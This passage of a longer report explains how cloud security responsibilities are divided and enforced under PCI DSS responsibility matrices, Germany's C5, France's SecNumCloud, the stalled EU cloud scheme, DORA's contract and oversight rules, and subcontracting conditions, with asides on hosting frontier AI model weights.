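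But a provider's failure does affect its customers. If a shop pays a company to manage its firewalls and the company can't show that it meets the relevant parts of Requirement 1, the shop's assessor must treat those parts as "not in place" for the shop.

A customer can satisfy Requirement 12.8 while using a non-compliant provider, because 12.8 requires the customer only to monitor the provider's compliance status. The customer may still fail the requirements that the provider was supposed to meet.

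Providers can supply the evidence by undergoing an annual assessment and sharing the results with all their customers, or by taking part in assessments whenever customers ask. The first option is much cheaper for a company with thousands of customers. For example, AWS announced that it hired the assessment firm Coalfire and offers customers a package containing its attestation of compliance and a responsibility summary.

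The PCI Security Standards Council's *What evidence is a TPSP expected to provide to customers* tells providers to show that their assessment included the service the customer buys and the relevant requirements. A provider's name on a card brand's list of compliant companies may be enough for the yearly status check, if the list makes clear that it covers the service, but it does not prove that the provider meets particular requirements for the customer. Providers also cannot rely on the short self-assessments designed for merchants, which the Council considers insufficient evidence for providers' customers.

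### What gives the matrix force

Under PCI DSS, a customer needs the information in the provider's matrix to pass its own assessment, and it can cite a requirement when it asks the provider for it. The provider's assessor checks that the provider has a process for answering such requests, and the customer's assessor examines the controls that the matrix assigns to the customer. Without these requirements and checks, a provider could leave its matrix vague or out of date, and a customer could ignore it.

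PCI DSS itself sets no fines, but a merchant that fails to comply may be fined or lose the right to take cards under the card brands' rules and its agreement with its acquirer. An online shop that could no longer take cards might have to close, so it has a strong reason to get the details from its provider.

Brands and acquirers can also order extra checks under Appendix A3. The Council suggests these for companies that handle large volumes of card data or have had significant or repeated breaches. The checks are meant to show that controls keep working between annual assessments.

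Acquirers and card brands also have some power over providers. According to the Council's 2016 guidance, an acquirer or brand may forbid a merchant to use a provider it considers risky. For certain services, some brands allow only providers they list as compliant. A barred provider loses business from many merchants at once.

This pressure is weaker on a provider that has no assessment of its own and offers a service the brands do not restrict. If it ignores a customer's request under 12.9.2, there may be no assessor to record the failure. The customer would then have to bring the provider's systems into its own assessment, find another provider or fail the affected requirements.

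### Generic matrices and the Council's guidance

The telecommunications company Allstream includes a vague acknowledgement in its *Service Provider PCI-DSS Responsibility Matrix* (2022), which was written under an earlier version of the standard. It says that it "may be responsible" for managing components "such as routers, firewalls, databases, physical security, or servers". Customers could not tell from this wording whether Allstream managed their firewalls. Allstream adds that customers keep ultimate responsibility for their own compliance.

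The Council allows a provider to define the same responsibilities for all its customers. Google's matrix does this, but it still states who is responsible for each requirement and type of product. Salesforce's *PCI Responsibility Matrix* (2026), updated in July 2026, covers a particular group of products, including the AI agent service Agentforce. Smaller companies also produce matrices. Layer3Cloud's *PCI DSS Shared Responsibility Matrix* (2026) names the infrastructure services it covers and cites requirements 12.8.5, 12.9.1 and 12.9.2 as part of its basis.

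Merchants have had broader complaints about providers. A legal commentary on JD Supra about the August 2014 first edition of the Council's guidance describes providers that refused to compensate merchants for unauthorised access to card data, or to permit audits after the merchant had chosen the provider. Requirement 12.9.2 now helps merchants get information, but it does not decide who pays for a breach.

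The Council responded by recommending more detailed contracts. Its 2016 guidance says a responsibility matrix is typically a schedule or appendix to an agreement, and suggests including notice periods, access for forensic investigators and whose policy prevails if the parties' policies conflict. It also recommends that the parties agree on who pays for notifying people after a breach and whether their insurance is adequate.

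The guidance includes a sample matrix with a row for each sub-requirement. Beside the usual choice of provider, customer or shared, it has three columns to fill in:

- what the customer's part covers;
- what the provider's part covers;
- how and when the provider will give the customer evidence of compliance.

In the Council's sample, Google could have used the second column of its row for outbound traffic to specify whose network it filters, and the third to specify whether a merchant should expect an annual attestation, a regular report or an immediate alert. The Council does not require anyone to use the sample, so a merchant that wants this much detail may have to negotiate for it.

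Some providers will still refuse to share evidence, often on grounds of confidentiality. The Council suggests first asking for a redacted report or a supervised viewing. If that fails, the merchant can ask the provider to state in writing that it refuses and to describe what its service covers. This gives the merchant a record to show its assessor, but the requirements remain "not in place" until someone proves that the provider meets them.

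## European cloud certification and the dispute over foreign control

A government with legal power over a cloud provider can order it to hand over a customer's data, even if the provider has performed every control that the responsibility matrix assigns to it. European governments disagree about whether a security certificate should deal with this risk. Germany's scheme requires providers to disclose it, France's scheme excludes most providers that foreign companies control, and the EU has failed for years to agree on a common rule.

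### Germany's C5 and its criteria for customers

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, or C5, which sets minimum security requirements for providers. Since the 2020 edition, C5 has also contained criteria for customers, which describe the customer's responsibilities where its systems and staff interact with the provider's service. A 2025 draft of the newest edition called these "Complementary Customer Criteria", according to the IT company adesso.

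Both the name and the idea resemble SOC 2's complementary user entity controls. Suppose a provider stores encryption keys and lets the customer decide who may use them. The provider's criterion covers how it guards the keys, and the matching customer criterion would cover removing former employees from the list of users. A German federal guidance document, released by the freedom-of-information site FragDenStaat, makes customers responsible for their criteria and calls this work decisive for the security of a cloud service. But it says only that public bodies "should" take the criteria into account.

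Independent auditors attest whether a provider meets C5. BSI's *C5 introduction* explains that BSI neither selects the auditors nor checks their reports. It expects each customer to order the report, analyse it every year and decide whether C5's minimum requirements are enough for its own use. GAO found that many US agencies neglected this kind of review, and C5 has no central body that would do it for customers.

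C5 is not binding in itself, but a law can require it. Since 1 July 2025, cloud services used in German health care have needed a C5 Type 2 attestation, according to the audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025).

### The 2026 edition of C5

BSI published C5:2026 in April 2026. It has 168 criteria, up from 121, according to KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services*. BSI has divided the criteria into sub-criteria so that providers can match each one to a particular control. It has also expanded key management from two controls to 14 and added controls on subjects such as patching and containers (packages that hold an application and the software it needs). Audit reports must now show how the provider met each requirement, dealt with deviations and involved subcontractors such as data centres.

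Providers may adopt the new edition early. KPMG says it becomes binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue C5:2026*, it applies to audit engagements that begin on or after that date. A provider whose audit year spans 1 June 2027 should ask its auditor which edition to use.

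C5:2026 handles foreign law through disclosure. According to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, a provider and any parent company must state which law they are subject to and where customers' data is. C5 also has criteria for government requests. One of them, as paraphrased in The Art of Service's *C5 (Germany) INQ-02*, requires a provider to tell the affected customers about a request without undue delay, unless the law forbids it or there are clear signs of unlawful activity.

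An American provider can therefore meet C5 in full. Its German customers will know that US law applies to it and can choose another provider if they object. But if a US court orders the provider to keep a request secret, customers may never find out that the provider has handed over their data.

### SecNumCloud's service agreement

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sets out version 3.2 of the requirements for the country's SecNumCloud scheme in *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). ANSSI argues that negotiating security separately for each hosting project has reached its limits, because providers sell ready-made packages that individual customers can rarely change. Some of the US agencies in GAO's audit made the same complaint.

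The requirements include a diagram that divides the layers of each type of service between provider and customer, but a footnote accepts that other divisions exist. The details go into a service agreement, which the provider must conclude with each customer and cannot change without that customer's consent. It must state:

- the duties, rights and responsibilities of the provider, the customer and any third party involved in the service;
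- anything that the provider excludes from its responsibility;
- whether the provider backs up the customer's data and, if not, what the customer must do to back it up;
- whether the provider allows remote access for administration or support.

The agreement also assigns responsibility for administrators. The provider is always responsible for infrastructure administrators, while either party may be responsible for system, network and security administrators. Some tasks are divided between the two parties. For example, the provider must supply a tool for reviewing the access rights of the customer's users, and the customer must carry out the reviews.

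An auditor recognised by ANSSI must examine the service every year. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* describes the grid that evaluation centres use for the qualification itself, which lists each requirement and the minimum checks for it. Customers can complain to ANSSI, which may suspend, withdraw or narrow a provider's qualification. If a provider loses its qualification, the customer can end the contract without penalty.

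A qualified provider may still sell unqualified services, so a customer must insist that the agreement describes the service it is buying as qualified. For an unqualified service, ANSSI advises customers to demand a list of every SecNumCloud requirement that the service does not meet.

### Limits on ownership, location and staff

Version 3.2 added conditions meant to protect customers' data from non-EU law.

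| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Headquarters | The provider's registered office, central administration and main establishment are in an EU state |
| Ownership | No single non-EU entity holds more than 24% of the shares or votes, and all of them together hold no more than 39% |
| Influence | Non-EU entities have no contractual veto and cannot appoint most of the board |
| Location | The provider stores and processes the data in the EU, and administers and monitors the service from there |
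| Suppliers | A supplier based or controlled outside the EU has no technical means of obtaining the data |
| Staff | The provider vets everyone involved in the service, and vets powerful administrators more strictly |

The two ownership limits apply together. If two American funds each held 20% of a provider, each would be under the individual limit, but their combined 40% would disqualify the provider. Holdings of 24% and 15% would pass. A European subsidiary wholly owned by an American company would fail however good its security was. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said that to qualify, any AWS service would have to meet SecNumCloud 3.2, including its protection against non-EU law. France does not recognise C5 as equivalent.

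The vetting rule concerns a person's background and does not mention nationality, and support staff may work from outside the EU. If they need to see a customer's data, the customer must first give explicit consent. The support worker must have passed the stricter vetting and connect through a secure gateway, where another vetted person watches in real time and can block any action. The provider then logs what the worker did and withdraws access. A developer could copy this procedure almost unchanged into a hosting contract for weights, because it specifies who does what at each step.

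A foreign government could also order a supplier to stop serving the provider. ANSSI therefore requires the provider to be able to keep its service running without that supplier, using its own skills or at least two other companies, unless the supplier is itself qualified.

ANSSI still requires providers that meet these conditions to list the remaining risks from non-EU laws aimed at collecting customers' data without their consent, and to give customers the assessment on request.

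### The EU scheme and the lost immunity clause

The EU Cloud Services Certification Scheme (EUCS) was supposed to replace national schemes with a single certificate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, released a first draft in December 2020. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 provides for three assurance levels, which differ in the attackers they address and in how closely an evaluator examines the service.

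| Level | Risks it is meant to reduce | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of technical documents |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Tests for publicly known vulnerabilities and for working security functions |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same tests, plus penetration testing |

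The EUCS levels indicate how strong an attacker the safeguards should resist, which the Cloud Security Alliance's AI matrix does not. EUCS would probably divide duties much as C5 does. According to Digital Policy Alert, ENISA derived the Substantial level from C5:2020, and BSI then aligned C5:2026 with that level.

The dispute was over whether the highest certification level should include a "sovereignty" requirement. Some governments wanted one, according to EUISS, the EU's security research institute, because US laws such as the CLOUD Act and FISA make it easier for the US government to obtain data. The CLOUD Act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control" wherever the provider stores it, so moving the data to Europe does not exempt it. FISA lets US intelligence agencies compel providers to help them monitor foreigners abroad.

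Drafts from 2022 and 2023 reserved the scheme's top level for providers with headquarters in the EU and no controlling owner outside it. A March 2024 draft dropped this requirement for immunity from non-EU law. It required providers only to disclose where they keep data and which laws apply, an approach close to Germany's.

France then risked losing its own rules, because national schemes normally lapse once the EU adopts a common one. The expert group was due to approve the text on 18 June 2024, but the item was removed from the agenda the weekend before. According to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*, the Commission had still not told governments whether they could add their own sovereignty criteria. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reported that by January 2026 the EU had formally adopted only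 one scheme under the Act, and it was not the cloud scheme.

On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act. It would limit certification schemes to technical risks and keep them voluntary unless EU or national law made them mandatory, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The final draft of EUCS was still pending at the time.

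Other laws would deal with foreign control. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) says the same package includes separate measures on foreign suppliers to critical sectors. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package* says that the new Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act will together fill the gaps on sovereignty, and that work on EUCS will then resume. cloudmagazin (2026) reported in April that the Cloud and AI Development Act was still in the legislative process.

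### The arguments over foreign control

France has led the governments that want the certificate to require immunity from foreign law. European companies including Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Orange objected in 2024 when this requirement was removed from the draft. They argue that a provider must obey a valid order from a government with power over it. Guards, access rules and the provider's own encryption cannot help, because the company that receives the order also operates them. On this view, a "High" certificate that ignores the risk would mislead the buyers who need it most. Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, makes a similar case for a "High+" level in *Enhancing the Cybersecurity Act to Finalise a Robust EUCS Scheme* (2025). It considers non-technical requirements essential to a comprehensive approach.

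The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the governments that questioned the immunity requirement, and American technology companies opposed it through their trade associations. Opponents regard ownership limits as protectionism because the limits exclude companies for their nationality and leave European buyers with fewer and costlier services. They also expect security to suffer if customers have to leave large providers that can afford more specialists and see attacks worldwide. BSA, a software industry association, told ANSSI that it welcomed SecNumCloud's use of voluntary, internationally recognised standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, but objected to the draft's rules on location and immunity.

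Both sides can be right because they are worried about different risks. French ownership would not have fixed the faulty token check that let Storm-0558 into Exchange Online, and customers would still have been exposed to US court orders if the check had worked. The Exchange case also does not support the claim that size guarantees security. A customer choosing a provider needs to know about both risks, and a single certificate that combined them could hide a weakness in either. The Commission's plan to separate them is therefore sensible, but until the other laws exist, EU certification leaves foreign orders to national schemes.

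Germany has already started to separate them. In April 2026, BSI published a second catalogue, Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A), which assumes that the provider meets C5:2026. BSI's vice-president, quoted in heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, says that C3A is not binding but that laws or tenders could make it a minimum requirement. According to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, the cloud association CISPE objects that C3A does not protect customers against US laws and cements their dependence on the technology giants.

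### Customer-held keys and data in use

Ordinary customer controls do not limit a government's power over the provider. Even if a customer reviews its accounts every week and reads every audit report, the provider will still have to obey a government order to hand over data. A responsibility matrix cannot prevent that disclosure, but it can require the provider to check the order's legal basis, contest it where the law allows and notify the customer. It can also record who accepted the remaining risk.

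If the customer alone holds the keys, encryption can keep a file unreadable to others even though the provider may have to hand it over. ANSSI recommends such encryption even to customers of SecNumCloud-qualified providers, warning that the qualification offers contractual commitments but no strong technical guarantee against access by the provider itself. French courts can also order a French-owned provider to hand over data.

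The protection depends on whether the provider's machines ever need to read the data.

| Arrangement | What the provider can hand over under an order |
|---|---|
| Provider holds the keys | Readable data at any time |
| Customer's external key system unlocks data for the provider's service | Encrypted files at rest; readable data while the service is using it |
| Customer encrypts before uploading and never decrypts in the cloud | Encrypted files, plus records such as file sizes and access times |

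A hospital's encrypted backups fit the last row, but its live patient database does not, because the database software must read records to search them. According to arc42's *C3A*, C3A includes a requirement for external key management or an equivalent. With external key management, the customer can refuse to decrypt more data but cannot take back what the provider's machines have already read. Whether a court can make a provider copy data while it is decrypted depends on the law and the order. A provider that administers the machines can usually make such a copy, unless it uses confidential computing, which is meant to hide the machines' memory from the provider.

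The same distinction applies to frontier weights. A developer can encrypt an archived model and keep the key elsewhere, so the host has nothing useful to surrender, but this does not protect the weights while the model is running on the host's chips. Encryption also does not protect against an order to switch the service off.

The exception also protects only against orders to the host. If an American developer rents machines from a SecNumCloud provider, a US court can still order the developer to produce its own weights and keys. If it rents machines in a third country, that country's government also gains power over the host. A developer therefore has to decide which governments it will tolerate having such power when it chooses a host and a location, before it assigns any controls.

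## Contract terms that financial regulators require for cloud outsourcing

France's SecNumCloud scheme prescribes a service agreement only for providers that volunteer for the qualification. EU law, by contrast, requires banks and insurers to include certain terms in their contracts with any cloud provider, and financial regulators oversee the largest providers directly.

### The bank stays responsible

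A bank that pays a cloud provider to run its computer systems keeps its duties to its regulator. If the provider loses payment records, the regulator will ask the bank to explain. Without this rule, a bank could escape supervision by moving its work to a company that no financial regulator supervises.

The EU sets out this principle in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022), which has applied since January 2025. Under Article 28, a financial firm that uses information and communication technology (ICT) services remains "fully responsible" at all times for meeting its obligations under DORA and financial services law. The firm must assess the risks before it signs a contract, and may use only providers that comply with appropriate security standards. It must also keep a register of its ICT contracts for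 its regulator.

Regulators also limit how much a firm can outsource. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* describes guidelines that the European Banking Authority published in September 2026 for services other than ICT. The guidelines require contract clauses similar to DORA's and keep an older rule against firms becoming "empty shells", which have outsourced so much that little remains for a regulator to supervise. According to Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026), the Authority has not yet set the date when the guidelines will start to apply.

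### Clauses for every ICT contract

Article 30(1) of DORA requires the parties to allocate their rights and obligations clearly and to put the full contract in one written document. Article 30(2) lists the minimum contents of all ICT contracts, including those for minor services.

| Point | What the contract must include |
|---|---|
| (a) | A complete description of the services, and whether the provider may subcontract any that support a critical function |
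| (b) | The countries or regions where the provider works and keeps data, and a duty to give notice before changing them |
| (c) | Provisions on the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data |
| (d) | Access to the data, and its recovery and return, if the provider becomes insolvent or closes, or the contract ends |
| (e) | Descriptions of service levels |
| (f) | Help with incidents that involve the service, free or at a price agreed in advance |
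| (g) | Full cooperation with the firm's regulators |
| (h) | Termination rights and minimum notice periods |
| (i) | Conditions for the provider's part in the firm's security training |

Point (f) prevents a provider from setting the price of its help after a breach, when the bank needs help most and cannot look for another provider. Point (b) lets a bank find out about a change of location before its data comes under another country's laws.

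Point (d) mainly protects a bank from losing its data. It requires the provider to return the data but not to delete its own copies. A frontier AI developer leaving a host would also need a deletion clause.

The list also omits compensation, so a contract can contain every clause in the table and still cap what the provider owes.

### Extra clauses for critical functions

Article 30(3) requires further contract clauses for services that support a "critical or important function", broadly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its ability to comply with the law. A bank that runs its payment system on rented servers would need all of these clauses.

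The service levels must include precise targets, so that the bank can tell when the provider misses one and demand a correction. For example, a target of 99.95% availability over a 30-day month allows about 22 minutes of downtime. The provider must also tell the bank about any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the targets.

The provider must maintain and test contingency plans and have security measures that suit the bank's regulatory duties. It must also take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers. Without this clause, a provider could restrict the tests to the bank's own systems.

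The audit clause is the strongest of these terms. The bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator must have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and no other contract term may limit those rights in practice. They can copy relevant documents on site that are critical to the provider's operations. By contrast, a customer that relies on a SOC 2 report sees only what the provider's own auditor chose to examine.

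These rights have a practical limit in a public cloud, where thousands of customers share the same buildings and machines. One bank's inspectors might see another customer's data or disrupt its service. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, DORA lets the parties agree on another form of assurance. A bank should settle what that evidence will be before it signs, because the provider could otherwise use the exception to offer only its usual audit report.

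### The right to leave

Article 28(7) requires that a bank be able to end an ICT contract in four situations:

- the provider significantly breaches the law or the contract;
- the bank's monitoring uncovers circumstances that could change how the provider performs;
- the provider has proven weaknesses in its management of ICT risk, particularly in protecting data;
- the arrangement prevents the regulator from supervising the bank effectively.

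A bank's right to end a contract is of little use if it has no alternative to the provider, so Article 28(8) of DORA requires an exit strategy for critical functions. The bank must identify alternatives and plan how to move its data to another provider or back in-house. It must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must also set an "adequate" transition period during which the old provider keeps the service running, but DORA does not specify its length.

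These rights are hardest to use against the largest providers. The European Union lists the cost and difficulty of moving to a competitor among its criteria for deciding which providers are critical. A bank that has built its payment system around one cloud company's databases may need years to carry out even a tested exit plan. If the provider knows this, the bank gains little leverage by threatening to leave.

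### How the EU oversees critical providers

DORA gives regulators some power over the providers themselves. Three EU bodies, the European Supervisory Authorities, oversee critical providers. One is responsible for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one, ESMA, for securities markets.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the three authorities chose the first critical providers. They collected data from financial firms' registers of contracts and worked with national regulators to assess each provider's importance. They then notified the providers they considered critical, heard their objections and made the final decisions. DORA's criteria cover the damage a large failure would do, the importance of the firms that depend on the provider, their direct or subcontracted reliance on it for critical functions, and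 how easily they could replace it.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published on 18 November 2025, names 19 providers:

- **Cloud and software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP.
- **Data centres:** Equinix and InterXion.
- **Telecommunications:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange.
- **Consulting and IT services:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services.
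- **Financial data and technology:** Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk.

DORA's overseers can examine Equinix's data centres as well as the cloud services that run inside such buildings. The payment-card standard's extra rules for shared hosting, by contrast, do not apply to data-centre companies.

One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each provider. It can investigate the provider, inspect its premises and demand documents, including contracts and audit reports. It examines, among other things, physical security, incident reporting, testing and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. It can then recommend changes, for example to how the provider encrypts data or installs patches, or advise it not to use a particular subcontractor. The providers pay fees to fund this oversight.

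After at least 30 days' notice, the Lead Overseer can fine a provider that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. The fine can reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A provider with annual turnover of €36.5 billion takes in €100 million on an average day, so it could owe €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months, roughly 0.5% of its annual turnover.

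A provider does not face these fines for rejecting a recommendation. It has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it will not. If it does not reply, or its explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer will normally publish its name and the nature of the problem. National regulators must also warn the financial firms that use the service, and those firms must take the risk into account. As a last resort, a regulator can order firms to suspend the service or end their contracts.

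The provider would lose business under such an order, but the banks would also be disrupted, so regulators must consider this harm and give banks time to move. FedRAMP faces the same problem when it considers revoking a certification.

Oversight is also weaker outside the EU. Financial firms may use a critical provider based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. The Lead Overseer can inspect premises in a non-EU country only if the provider consents and that country's authorities do not object. Many of the 19 providers belong to American groups. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

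The overseers appear not to have fined a provider or publicly named one for rejecting a recommendation. Providers may be cooperating, or the first examinations may still be at an early stage. The overseers normally send recommendations to the provider and national regulators without publishing them, so outsiders cannot easily tell which.

The authorities' public work has mostly concerned financial firms. In July 2026, they issued a statement on how firms should manage the risks of frontier AI models. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, the statement creates no new legal duties for AI providers, but they should expect banks to ask more about their security and subcontractors. In June, the authorities had published their first annual report on major ICT incidents. Financial firms reported 3,383 of these in 2025, and about 29% began with a failure at an outside provider, according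 to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Only about 10% were cybersecurity incidents, which helps to explain why so many of DORA's clauses concern keeping a service running.

### The UK's critical third parties

The UK has a similar regime that covers fewer companies. The Treasury decides which providers are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, with oversight beginning on 13 July 2026. The Treasury has since added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

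UK regulators have more direct power over the providers' conduct than the EU's overseers, who can only recommend changes and rely on banks and national regulators to apply pressure. In the UK, providers must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Regulators can also make and enforce further rules for them, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. But these powers cover only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

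### What the clauses leave to a matrix

DORA's clauses set out what each party may demand and what it can do if the other fails to meet its obligations, but they seldom specify who performs a particular control. The table compares four of these clauses with the rows of a responsibility matrix.

| Clause | What the contract settles | What a matrix would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The contract includes terms on confidentiality and integrity | Who encrypts the data, who holds the keys and who reviews their use |
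| Incident help | The provider must help, free or at an agreed price | Who watches each log and who disables a stolen account |
| Service levels | The targets the provider must meet | Who configures backups and who tests that they work |
| Audit | Who may inspect the provider | Which controls the inspector should expect to find there |

Article 30(1) comes closest to requiring a responsibility matrix, since it calls for a clear allocation of rights and obligations. But a contract can clearly assign the provider the obligation to "keep data confidential" without specifying who replaces an encryption key.

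Providers often add DORA's terms to their existing contracts through an addendum. The *DORA Addendum* from BIT, a Dutch provider, opens by adopting DORA's definitions and defining "Services" as the ICT services that BIT supplies under its existing agreement with the customer. BIT can therefore use the same wording for a customer that rents a bare server and one that buys a fully managed system. But the first customer may have to patch its own operating system, while BIT might do that for the second. The parties need a more detailed document to record that difference.

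A matrix, by contrast, can assign patching to the provider without giving the customer any right to inspect the work, get help after a failure or leave. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests attaching the matrix to the contract, which would suit banks too. The bank's auditors could use the matrix to see which controls to look for at the provider, and the audit clause would give them access to the provider's premises.

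### Capital One's penalty

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, enforced the same principle in August 2020, when it fined Capital One $80 million over a breach of the rented infrastructure the bank used. The 2019 breach exposed the personal information of about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians. The fine was the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020).

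Capital One kept the data on AWS, but the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) does not mention Amazon. It makes findings against three parts of the bank:

- **Management** had not established effective risk assessment before moving systems to the cloud in about 2015. It also had inadequate network security, inadequate controls against data loss and poor handling of alerts.
- **Internal audit** missed numerous weaknesses in the cloud environment and did not report effectively on those it found.
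- **The board** did not take effective action to hold management accountable for some of the problems that internal audit had raised.

Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. The OCC (2020) also criticised the bank for failing to correct the deficiencies promptly, but credited it for notifying customers and fixing problems after the breach. The bank had to form a compliance committee that reported its progress every quarter, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. The OCC later lifted this requirement.

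A correct matrix would have assigned the firewall settings to Capital One, because under AWS's model the customer configures its own firewall. An analyst quoted by American Banker includes a weakness in a cloud firewall's configuration among the root causes of the breach. But the OCC's findings were much broader. It expected the bank to assess the move to the cloud beforehand, to have auditors who could find weaknesses in a cloud system, and to have directors who acted on the auditors' reports. A matrix entry marked "customer" does not assign these jobs to anyone within the bank.

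The case only partly tests the principle, because the OCC penalised the bank for its own failures. It does not show what would happen to a bank whose provider made the mistake, as Microsoft did with its token checks. Under DORA, that bank would still have to answer to its regulator. Since the bank could not have repaired the fault itself, the regulator would probably ask how the bank had chosen and monitored the provider, and whether it had a workable plan for continuing without that provider.

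### Can a small bank get these terms?

A small insurer, like the smaller agencies in GAO's audit, is unlikely to persuade Amazon or Microsoft to rewrite a contract. DORA still holds the insurer responsible if it cannot get a required clause, so a rule meant to control providers can mostly burden the customers with the least bargaining power.

DORA's mandatory clauses give a small insurer some of the bargaining power of much larger banks. Every financial firm in the EU must have these clauses in its contracts, so a provider that refuses them gives up the whole market. The clauses help most where DORA states a term outright, such as the right to audit. They help less where DORA leaves the details open, such as the length of the transition period, the price of help after an incident and the provider's liability. The provider usually drafts those terms, and a small customer may have to accept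 them.

Standard clauses could fill some of these gaps. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, has pointed firms to model cloud terms that the European Commission was preparing under another law, the Data Act. The model terms cover exit, security, business continuity, liability and a provider's power to change the contract on its own. EIOPA expected them to help firms comply with DORA, although the Commission did not write them specifically for that purpose. DORA only requires the parties to consider using public standard clauses when they negotiate, so a provider can still decline them.

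A small firm may have the right to audit a data centre but no staff who know what to look for. Several firms can solve this by pooling their audits, sharing one team of specialists and its costs. DORA allows this, and for technically complex services it requires each firm to check that the auditors, pooled or not, have suitable skills. Pooling also means fewer inspections for the provider. But the team can examine only what the firms have in common, such as the building, the provider's staff and its shared systems. Each firm still has to check its own settings, such as the firewall settings that failed at Capital One.

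DORA lets the smallest firms (microenterprises) agree to delegate their audit rights to an independent third party, which they can ask for information at any time. This arrangement is affordable but weaker, because the provider appoints the third party, as it does the auditor for a SOC 2 report.

Direct oversight most helps customers without bargaining power. The Lead Overseer can demand documents that a provider would never show a small insurer, and can inspect systems on behalf of every financial firm that uses them. A similar overseer could examine the companies that host frontier weights. But the Lead Overseer does not negotiate an individual customer's contract or check that customer's settings, and it does not oversee most providers. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, contrasts the 19 providers on the EU list with unlisted providers that had disruptive incidents. A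 small insurer that uses an unlisted provider can rely only on its contract, its own checks and any audit it can afford to share with other customers.

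## Subcontractors and the chain behind a cloud service

A contract gives a customer rights against the company that signed it. Suppose a bank rents servers from a cloud company, and their matrix makes the cloud company responsible for physical access. The cloud company has no servers in that region, so it rents them from a server operator, which keeps them in a building owned by a third company. The building owner's guards then control physical access to the bank's data, but the bank's contract is with the cloud company.

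The cloud company must still answer to the bank for the guards' mistakes, but the bank has no contract with the building owner, so it can't instruct the guards or ask for the visitor log. It may not know whose building it is. The cloud company's SOC 2 report may not help either if it carves out the subcontractors.

### The EU's conditions for subcontracting

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets the conditions under which a bank may let its provider subcontract a service that supports a critical or important function. It applies to financial firms and not directly to their suppliers, so any duty on the cloud company has to come through its contract with the bank, and any duty on the server operator through its contract with the cloud company.

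Before signing, the bank must check that the cloud company can assess possible subcontractors, can name every one that supports the critical service, and has the staff and money to monitor them. The bank also needs its own staff who can monitor the subcontracted risks, and it must assess what would happen if a subcontractor failed, what risks come with the subcontractor's location, and whether anything would obstruct an audit. It repeats this part of the assessment periodically.

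The bank's contract must then deal with several ways in which a chain can fail.

| Problem | What the contract must specify |
|---|---|
| The provider blames its subcontractor | The provider is responsible for the subcontracted service |
| Nobody watches the subcontractor | The provider monitors it and reports to the bank |
| The subcontractor owes the bank nothing | The subcontractor grants the bank and its regulators the same access, inspection and audit rights as the provider does |
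| Security is weaker further down | The provider's contract with the subcontractor specifies security standards |
| The subcontractor stops performing | The provider keeps the service running throughout the chain |
| Data moves | Where the subcontractor processes or stores it, where relevant |

The audit right is the term most likely to fail, because it appears in a contract that the subcontractor has not signed. The cloud company must get the server operator to grant the right in their own contract, and the server operator must get the same right from the building owner in its lease. If the lease omits it, the building owner can turn away the bank's inspectors, even if the bank's own contract includes the right.

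None of these terms divides responsibility for a control. The contract must identify security standards for the server operator, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to record who watches the cameras and who reviews the list of people with keys.

### Changes to the chain

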